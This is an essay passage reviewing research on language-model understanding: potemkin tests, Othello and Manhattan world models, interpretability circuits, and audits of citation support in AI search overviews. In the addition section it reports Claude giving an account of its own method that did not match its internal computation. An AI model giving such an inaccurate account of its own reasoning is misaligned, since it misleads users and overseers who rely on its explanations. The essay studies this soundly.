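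The two automated tests also give quite different results for the same models. o3-mini almost never disagreed with its own examples but misgraded a third of its answers, while Claude-3.5 often disagreed with its own examples but misgraded the fewest answers. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their results should be more alike.

### Is a definition a fair keystone?

A definition works as a keystone only if nobody who misunderstands the concept can give a correct one, but many students who misunderstand a concept can still define it. For example, they memorise "no player can be better off without making another worse off" for an exam but can't find the Pareto optimal outcomes in a table of payoffs.

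Mancoridis and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tried stricter keystones, consisting of a definition plus up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classification questions right. In the conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. The paper calls this a modest gain, though the share more than doubled. The standard is also demanding. If the questions are independent, a model that gets 91 percent of them right will get all ten right only about 40 percent of the time.

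Some tasks required more than a grasp of the concept. One game theory task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each model had only nine, and many economics students might struggle with them too. Haikus and slant rhymes depend on syllables and sounds, which a language model doesn't receive directly, so failures on those concepts are weak evidence that it doesn't understand them, as with DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

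The models judged whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed signs of psychological biases such as the spotlight effect, which is overestimating how much other people notice you. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists. Between 31 and 41 percent of the models' answers were wrong, but some of the posts can be read in more than one way, and a psychologist in the minority would also have been marked wrong.

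The biggest gap in the study is that no people did the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. They give examples, and the one about the triangle is convincing. But they chose these examples because people would find them easy, so the examples can't show how people would do on the whole set. If people who define a concept correctly also got 15 percent of the classifications wrong, the models' 27.5 percent would look much closer to human performance.

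In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) did test people, though on simpler material. They gave 400 people and seven models short texts such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. ChatGPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time. Falcon and Llama2 were right 66 percent of the time, and the seven models as a group did no better than chance.

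The gap between people and language models depended heavily on the form of the reply. The study's regression coefficients imply that a typical person got about 96 percent right when replies could be any length, and a typical language model about 44 percent. With one-word replies, the figures are roughly 95 and 69 percent. Someone who has understood a sentence should be able to answer in either form, as the people did, so the drop in the language models' accuracy with longer replies is some evidence that they did not understand the sentences.

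Dentella and colleagues add that even ChatGPT-4 did worse than the best people, since 51 of the 400 they tested made no mistakes. This is a little unfair, because it compares the best 51 of 400 people with the best of seven models, and most people made at least one mistake. Some of the marking is also debatable. One question said that Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, then asked whether anyone kissed Molly. The answer marked correct was "no", although the text doesn't strictly rule it out.

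Dentella and colleagues tested models from around 2023, and the potemkin study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates in both studies are not a reliable guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The potemkin study gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning training helps. DeepSeek-R1 classified examples better than DeepSeek-V3, and its answers contradicted each other less often, but it got 52 percent of the edits wrong, compared with 36 percent for V3.

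### Altered stories and reasoning models

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from stories like Ullman's. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The models made almost no mistakes on the standard stories. They may have seen these famous stories in training, so de Haan and colleagues also wrote new ones based on Ullman's alterations.

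On ten of the 14 questions about the new stories, Claude scored 100 percent with its reasoning switched on and 70 percent with it switched off. The other reasoning models scored between 85 and 90 percent. Without reasoning, Claude said that a man who had just put toys in a shoe box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and got half marks.

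GPT-5 was the only model to score on the remaining four questions, getting half marks on two of them. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and that Adu would look on the chest. That answer seems to be wrong because a flower on a suitcase is in plain view, so Adu would see it as soon as he came back.

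De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's mistake also looks a lot like the result of a shortcut, in which a familiar type of story triggers its familiar answer. Adding a sentence saying that the flower is clearly visible from the door could help distinguish these explanations. If the models then answered correctly, the problem was probably picturing the scene. If they still said "on the chest", a shortcut would be the better explanation.

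Memory of the published stories can't easily explain the ten successes, because these stories were new. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that reasoning training made the models better at finding answers they could already sometimes reach, and the successes don't show that it gave them a new ability. The improvement is still a gain in robust competence for someone who relies on the system. However, the study is small, and Claude was the only model the researchers could run both with and without reasoning.

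### Problems with no stored answer

Harder tests give stronger evidence against copying. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver has to apply to a new grid. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the test and mostly kept private. By 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on both.

A model can't look up the answer to an unpublished puzzle. This argument is weaker for FrontierMath than for ARC-AGI-2, because OpenAI commissioned many of the FrontierMath problems and has access to them. But even if some answers leaked, a partial version of Block's lookup table no longer plausibly explains how the best models do mathematics.

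The scores don't show how much the models understand. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and guess that it continues. A mathematician would want to know why it continues. On a grid puzzle, a system could try thousands of candidate rules and keep one that fits the examples. Both methods work on new problems, so they go beyond surface competence, but neither requires understanding.

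Language models have also helped solve problems that nobody had solved before, so there was no solution to copy. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023. It looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, another program scored the results, and the best attempts went back into the prompt. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

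A system with a checker like this can succeed even if the model is wrong nearly every time, because the system discards the failures. A record of solving open problems this way is little help in judging how far to trust the model's answer to a patient who asks about painkillers, since the patient gets one answer and has no program to check it. A full written proof is better evidence of the model's own understanding, because mathematicians can check each step and ask the model which step would fail without a particular assumption.

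### Fluent writing and poor grammar judgments

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) found in *M-GATE* that language models that can write a language well often can't tell when a sentence in it is wrong, though people who write it well usually can. The researchers, who work for RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services company, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. In each of 30 languages, the models had to say whether each of 100 sentences contained a mistake, and half of the sentences did.

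Professional linguists wrote the sentences to test points of grammar that mostly don't exist in English. The Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand" should end in "Thaimaahan", but one sample sentence ends in "Thaimaaseen". Three of the five models the linguists used to try out sentences accepted it. The researchers also kept the correct and incorrect sentences similar in length, so that models couldn't use length to tell them apart.

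They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepted, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78 percent of the faulty sentences and accepted 58 percent of the correct ones. For one language, that would be 39 of 50 faulty sentences caught and 29 of 50 correct ones accepted, which gives an MCC of about 0.37. Its actual average was 0.36, the highest of any model. Of the 53 models, 29 scored at or below chance. Many of the same models translated well into widely used languages.

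These scores understate how well the best models detect ordinary mistakes, because the linguists could submit a sentence only if it fooled at least two of the five models they tried it on. The researchers then picked the hardest sentences. On sentences not selected this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 0.94, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.90.

There is no human score to compare with these results. Other linguists reviewed every sentence, but they saw the intended answer and the explanation for it, so their approval doesn't show how well people would do unaided. Burkert and colleagues say that native speakers often make many of the mistakes themselves. A model trained on their writing will tend to accept these forms as normal. It may be accurate about how people use the language and still often be wrong about what the official rules allow.

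Reasoning had uneven effects here too. It raised GPT-5.5's score from −0.07 to 0.18 but lowered Grok 4.20's from 0.20 to almost zero, even though it improved Grok's translations. Because better translation doesn't guarantee better proofreading, a model's proofreading needs to be tested separately.

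## What is found inside language models

No test covers every case, so two systems that give the same answers may still work differently and fail on different cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but when the researchers looked inside the network, they found that it relied on actors' names, because some were associated with positive reviews and others with negative ones. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often changed the classification. A model that relied on what the reviewer said about the film could have scored as well and given the same answer after the name was replaced.

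Anyone could run that replacement test without looking inside, but they would first have to suspect the names.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds its results to it. Particular patterns of change across the list often stand for something, and researchers call these patterns features. One model had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active when the bridge was mentioned in different languages, described in different words or shown in images.

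To find the feature for something they already have in mind, researchers can average the list over many inputs where that thing, v, is present and subtract the overall average:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's internal numbers.

Studying a network is harder when researchers don't know what to look for. A network represents more concepts than it has units, so most units respond to a mixture of things. To separate the mixture, researchers train a second network to reproduce the first one's calculations with replacement units. Only a few of these are active at a time, and each tends to stand for one concept. Researchers can then calculate how much each unit contributes to later ones and trace the route from the prompt to the answer. A circuit is a set of components, usually spread over several layers,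 that carry out a procedure together.

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature that represents the information and check whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and had the model name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The model reached this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, rather than directly from the words in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile disorder.

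This is good evidence about one answer, but the drawing only approximates the network and doesn't show how the model would handle a different disease.

### The board in the Othello network

A board game makes it easier to check what a network represents, because the researchers know the position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on records of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip enemy discs trapped between two of their own. The network received only lists of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no description of the board or the discs' colours.

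After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It hadn't just memorised games, because another copy trained without any games that began with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The simplest type, a linear probe, was wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe had an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, against about 26 percent on the untrained network. The untrained network is an important control because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*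 (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later reported linear representations in the same network, so a probe can fail because it looks for information in the wrong form.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for it. If the network used this board to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered one. They almost always were, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. On positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions could not have appeared in any training game, so the network must have been computing legal moves from something like a board.

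In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learned the board layout. However, Othello has a small board and fixed rules. The original network also did less well when it was trained on championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the best probe got about 9 percent of squares wrong.

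### The taxi model and its map

A network's ability to make legal moves can be very weak evidence that it represents the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

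They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Let s be a sequence of moves that leads to the position q. A model has recovered the rules of its world W if, for every such sequence,

$$L^{m}(s)=L^{W}(q)$$

The left side is the set of continuations the model accepts after s, and the right side is the set the rules allow from q. Two routes to the same place should therefore have the same continuations. The Othello network trained on random games did well on this test, but the one trained on championship games usually failed it, perhaps partly because it learned from about 112,000 games rather than 20 million.

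The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks on shortest routes, nearly shortest routes and random wandering. Between 96 and 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

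The researchers then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random wandering. It had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so ordinary mistakes didn't explain the false streets. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that the model was in effect rebuilding its map at every turn.

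But this map came from the network's outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and found a good map there. They computed a feature for each intersection by the averaging method, and could use it to tell where the taxi was. They then tried to move the taxi, by changing the internal numbers h:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

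The intervention subtracts the feature for the taxi's real position, X, and adds the feature for another intersection, T. X and T were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the right move from T 93 percent of the time. With a random intersection's feature instead, it chose that move 8 percent of the time.

On this account, the network has a map but sometimes misidentifies the current intersection. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while those used to draw the map began 32 moves away. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The feature for another intersection may then outweigh it, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of rides with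 only legal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on rides with forced detours from 63 to 72 percent. The weakened signal therefore explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after it was corrected.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had independently changed the taxi test in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* because its routes required longer planning than the training data did. This supports the view that the original test did not separate a bad map from poor planning.

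The correction also applies to only one of the three networks. In the table, the detour results are from Vafa and colleagues, who replaced some of each network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. The last two columns, from Beckmann and colleagues, show the share of intersections the researchers could identify with at least 90 percent accuracy and how often they could read off the next intersection after a turn.

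| Training routes | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced | Intersections identified | Next intersection identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 6% | 0% | 13% | 24% |
| Nearly shortest | 4% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 51% | 99.6% | 89% |

The network that was best at finding the shortest route had a poor map in its internal representations, and the map implied by its outputs was also poor. A passenger who tested it on ordinary trips would have had no reason to suspect this.

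### How Claude added 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude added 36 and 59. According to Queloz and Beckmann's summary, it worked along two routes at once. One used stored sums to estimate that the answer was around 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer ended in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

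Neither route is enough alone, but together they give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

When asked how it had added two numbers to get 95, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. The network had used a different method. The parts of a network that produce an explanation can be different from the parts that did the sum.

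Someone who believed the explanation would also expect the wrong mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and so would the network if its estimate were 89. But 31 + 52 involves no carrying, so the child would not make that mistake, while the network would answer 73 instead of 83 if its estimate were 77.

The same problem arises with the painkiller question. A model may correctly explain that a drug makes bleeding more likely, even though its answer came from how often the two drug names occur together in warnings. The reader can check the explanation as a claim about drugs, but it is little or no evidence of how the model chose its answer. The steps that a reasoning model writes before answering are a bit different, because they become part of its input and can affect what follows, though they may not.

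Other models may add differently. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Given "What month is eight months after June?", it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. A general procedure like this is a better reason to expect success on new sums than well-phrased explanations are.

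### When explanations and results come apart

Claude got the sum right but wrongly described how it had calculated it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, examined whether correct explanations and successful actions go together in two engineering tasks. Ten times in a row, Claude Opus 4.5 received measurements, named the cause of a problem, chose a change from a fixed list and saw what happened. In one task it tried to make programs run faster and had only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. In the other it adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network and could see directly how training was going. An action counted as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

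In the first task, 72 percent of actions succeeded but only 41 percent of explanations were correct. For one program, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program sped up by about 1 percent, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the second task, 60 percent of actions succeeded and 90 percent of explanations were correct. In one case, the model correctly blamed a new training method for making training unstable, but with its fix the error measure was 1.17, up from 0.77.

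The second result is believable and not very surprising, since doctors also diagnose diseases they can't cure. The first is less certain because an appendix on the same programs gives average success rates for actions of 20 to 33 percent, depending on how much history the model received, with no explanation for the difference from 72 percent. If the true rate were 33 percent and the explanations still scored 41, explanations would beat actions in both tasks and there would be no reversal. The experiment also examined only outputs, so unlike the addition study, it can't show what produced the actions. It does support a modest warning that a model's remedy may fail even when its diagnosis is plausible.

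### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann use the addition case and similar cases to argue that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, work in parallel to produce one answer. They compare a model to a jury that sits in shifts. Each morning a new panel reads the earlier notes and adds its own, some expert and some careless. On the last day the jury has to give a single verdict, though no juror has understood the whole case.

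Some mechanisms can replace one another. GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers disable a component that copies the name, later components take over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections sufficient for a task and found several sets with little overlap.

Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers found a circuit that correctly identifies valid arguments by their form, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations" than one about edible fruits. In a bracket-matching task, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

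If this is right, a single answer, good or bad, is weak evidence of what a model can do. A model may have a good circuit and still answer badly because the circuit is inactive, applied to the wrong situation, outweighed by worse ones, or short of the computing steps it needs. It may also answer well by using a shortcut, such as the actors' names.

Researchers can also misinterpret what they find inside a network. If they find a reliable circuit for drug interactions and then a question that doesn't activate it, they can't conclude that the model is guessing, because it may be using another circuit. Finding a crude rule of thumb also doesn't prove that the whole process is crude. When Claude added numbers, for example, an imprecise estimate was half of a method that worked.

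Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret GPT-4o's failed rhymes, one of the potemkins that Mancoridis and colleagues reported. They suggest that this may be polyphonic understanding, since the model could state the rule and recognise the mistake. But they concede that the answers alone can't show whether the right circuit was missing or overridden. Unless someone finds the circuit, their view could come to give failure no weight, which would be the opposite bias to that of Mitchell and Krakauer, who give little weight to success.

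One objection is that human minds are divided as well. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple processes, and Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into fast and slow systems. People also give plausible reasons for their choices that don't match how they chose, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in a 1977 paper that Chacón Sartori cites.

Queloz and Beckmann accept most of this. They reply that in people the abilities to do, explain, predict and correct something go together often enough to justify treating a person as one mind. People also pull their scattered knowledge together with pen and paper, or by having to explain it to someone. The difference is therefore one of degree and depends on how closely the abilities go together in each case.

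### A criterion and its limits

Queloz and Beckmann hold that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if sound circuitry is recruited correctly and controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and that it uses this correspondence in a way that would reliably give correct answers over a stated range. The taxi network trained on random wandering has a sound map but recruits it wrongly when it loses its place. In the argument about apples, a sound circuit is active but does not control the output.

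A model's understanding can be described by its depth, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, and its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry governs the output. Training a model to reason may mainly improve the hold. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that a model without such training already had patterns for planning, checking and backtracking. Using a simple classifier to select the next step closed most of the gap with a reasoning model. This fits what de Haan and colleagues suspect, that reasoning training helps models find answers they could already sometimes reach.

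The criterion is more precise than asking whether a system "really" understands. Like the earlier definition, though, it seems to count a pocket calculator as understanding arithmetic, because the calculator's circuits mirror the structure of the sum and always control the display. The criterion also includes reliability in the meaning of "sound", which makes it partly true by definition that understanding justifies trust. Showing that the circuitry is sound remains the hard part.

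The strongest models are the hardest to examine internally because they are too big for anyone to reconstruct in full. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a full reconstruction is often unnecessary, because researchers can study one type of task at a time. They add that small models show what is possible, that larger ones tend to generalise better, and that developers increasingly publish evidence about the insides of new models. Where such evidence is missing, they fall back on testing behaviour with unfamiliar cases and changes of wording.

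Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody has a complete and agreed map of medicine to compare with a model's internal states. In the Othello and Manhattan studies, researchers could compare what they found with the true board and the true map. The preeclampsia study worked because doctors already knew how the features of that disease are connected, but doctors are most likely to consult a model about cases where they lack that knowledge.

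## Whether citing sources makes up for missing understanding

Patients can open the page that a model's answer cites, even though they can't examine the model's circuits. If people who understand the drugs wrote that page, and it supports the answer, a patient may not need the model to understand the drugs too. This works only if the page is correct and somebody checks that it supports the answer.

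### The dispute over what search is for

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a research proposal from Google, begins by claiming that people with a question would like to ask an expert but often use a search engine instead, which only gives them pages to choose from. Language models could already write direct answers, but the paper calls them "dilettantes" because they seemed to know a lot without truly understanding the world, made things up and couldn't cite documents to support what they wrote.

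In their proposal, Metzler and colleagues tried to fix the missing references and deliberately left understanding aside. They thought that a system with an expert's true understanding would probably require artificial general intelligence. They therefore asked for competence, defining a "domain expert" as a system whose results are as good as a human expert's, "with or without actual 'understanding'".

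Metzler and colleagues wanted to replace the search index with a single model trained on both words and document identifiers, so that it could name a document as easily as it produces a word. If someone asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, the model would cover both and cite a source for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. They also considered adding a separate citing step to an ordinary language model, but warned that the citations might not match the text. Google's AI Overviews still use a search index.

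Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus argument, replied in *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) with two objections, one about understanding and one about learning.

The objection about understanding is that a language model handles only the form of language, so nothing in its design ensures that the cited page supports the answer. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender write that such systems "lack any world model or understanding of the text they manipulate". That is too sweeping, given what researchers found inside the Othello network. Bender goes further in a newsletter post, *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), saying that when a language model's answers are correct, it is "just by chance". This is hard to reconcile with error rates that depend so heavily on how often a fact appears in the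 training text. But the worry about citations doesn't depend on either claim, because a model that understood drug interactions very well could still cite the wrong page for a true sentence.

The objection about learning would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Shah and Bender consider it the more important of the two, and Bender writes in the slides for *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024) that even a "100% correct searchbot" would be a bad way to get information. Someone who searches for a medical problem might see links to a university hospital, WebMD, a celebrity doctor and a patients' forum. By comparing them, the person learns which sources to trust and often finds a better question to ask. On the forum, they may also meet people with the same illness. A single answer, even a correct one, removes these opportunities.

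Some of Shah and Bender's examples fit only one of the objections. In one, an American asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the number depends on their insurance plan. A list of results would show the names of different insurers and hospitals, while a single answer would probably give a number that is useless to this person. But that is a wrong answer, which a system that never made mistakes would avoid by asking about the plan first.

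In another example, a tenant asks who can help her avoid eviction, and the matching pages come from local governments, charities and predatory companies. A perfect system would send her to a good charity, and she might keep her home, but she would learn less about recognising predatory companies. That is a loss, though many tenants would accept it.

Both papers argue from earlier research and don't test whether people learn less from direct answers. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites a study of 89 adults that counts against its argument. Among those who struggled with health information, a third found a suitable clinical trial when a conversational program guided their search, and none did with an ordinary search engine alone. People who can't find the right pages have few sources to compare. Shah and Bender also accept that direct answers can work for simple lookups, so their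 objection is strongest where good sources disagree or the person will face similar questions again.

### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Early tests of AI search tools found many bad citations. In a test published in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight tools to identify the source of excerpts from 200 news articles. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong, although the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. In a larger test, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in October 2025, journalists judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. Newer versions have since replaced the tools used in both tests.

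According to Xu and colleagues, Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Google also says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because Gemini has to work from retrieved pages.

Xu and colleagues ran trending queries in spring 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages its overview cited, which gave 98,020 verdicts.

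The cited pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims. For 4.1 percent, at least one cited page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted with one another. For 7.0 percent, the retrieved text didn't mention the claim. (The percentages add up to 100.1 because of rounding.) One overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said that the craft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site that none of its cited pages mentioned.

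The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11.0 percent, because the researchers couldn't read posts on social media or video sites, and 5,658 of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. The checker seems reliable, since its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 cases. About 58 percent of the overviews had at least one claim that the checker could not find in the cited pages.

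### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit from October, reports much worse results. The researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI built for testing chatbots, and got an overview for 96.4 percent of them. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They then used HallOumi, a small model designed for comparing text with documents, to check whether the pages cited for each statement supported it.

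HallOumi found support for 47.1 percent of the 12,175 cited statements it could judge. This is probably too low, because HallOumi was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 51 of the 67 that human coders considered supported (its sensitivity, 0.761) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (its specificity, 0.909). The researchers used these rates to correct the result:

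$$\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.471+0.909-1}{0.761+0.909-1}\approx 0.567$$

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7 percent. It rests on only 100 human judgments, so the true figure could plausibly be from 45 to 69 percent. A further 20.8 percent of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

One of the unsupported statements was in an overview answering a parent whose child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

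### Why the two audits disagree

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 55,393 trending queries | 3,611 health questions |
| Unit | A single claim | A paragraph or bullet point with a citation |
| Compared with | Every readable page the overview cites | Only the readable pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or about 56.7% when corrected |

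The questions were very different. Three-quarters of the trending queries had three words or fewer, and many were about sport, where the answer may be just a date or a score. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words. Some were conversations with a chatbot, which the researchers joined into one text and pasted into the search box, though few people search that way.

Agnoli and colleagues' results give only modest evidence for their suggestion that harder questions may explain their lower support rate. HallOumi accepted 52.2 percent of statements for the simplest questions and 46.3 percent for the most complex. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, it accepted 49.9 percent. These differences are small compared with the gap between the audits. Health as a topic doesn't explain the gap either, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of health claims, although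 they had only 74 health overviews.

The audits' different definitions of support probably explain more of the gap. Suppose an overview makes two true claims and cites a page that supports each, but swaps the links. Xu and colleagues would count both claims as supported, because each appears somewhere among the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues would count neither, because they check each claim against the page linked to it. That is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link next to a sentence, but Xu and colleagues' rule better tests whether the overview as a whole added anything to its sources.

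The choice of checker probably affects the results too. According to Agnoli and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported in April 2026 that a separate evaluation of AI Overviews with HallOumi found support for 67 percent of statements. That is also far below 89 percent. Running both checkers on the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of checker.

### Supported but wrong, right but unsupported

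An answer can match its source exactly without being true. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a text snippet naming Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. Google copies such snippets from web pages, so the source supported the answer word for word. But there is no fact about which language is ugliest, and Shah and Bender argue that the system should have challenged the question. To do so, a system has to detect that a source can't be right, and a citation doesn't help with that.

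A correct claim about the weather can fail a citation check. Suppose an overview at 8 a.m. correctly gives the chance of rain as 40 percent and cites a forecast page. By the time the researchers' program reads that page in the afternoon, the figure is 20 percent, and the program counts the claim as an error. Google takes such values from live data feeds, not from the text of the cited page. In the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather queries, Xu and colleagues found support for only 48.2 percent of claims, which they attribute to the delay between the overview and the check.

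A search engine's AI overview might correctly say that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, but link to a page on ibuprofen and stomach ulcers that never mentions warfarin. A careful reader who followed the link could then doubt good advice.

### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy with the scoring guides that physicians had written for HealthBench. An answer earns points for each thing it should contain and loses points for harmful content. One guide, for example, deducts eight points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, graded the answers.

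The overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored 54.2 percent on accuracy and 21.6 percent on completeness, and they lost even the accuracy points mostly for leaving something out, so the overall score doesn't mean that 62 percent of what they said was wrong. The scoring guides were written for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but physicians often disagreed.

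The errors are more worrying than the average. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named specific false or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of these overviews made at least one of them. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. When a question described an emergency, however, the overview recommended suitably urgent care 94.9 percent of the time.

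Citation support didn't predict accuracy. The rank correlation between the share of supported statements and the accuracy score was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, earning 40.4 percent of the points for accuracy and completeness compared with 39.2 percent. For short questions, support had a very weak positive correlation of 0.06 with this combined score.

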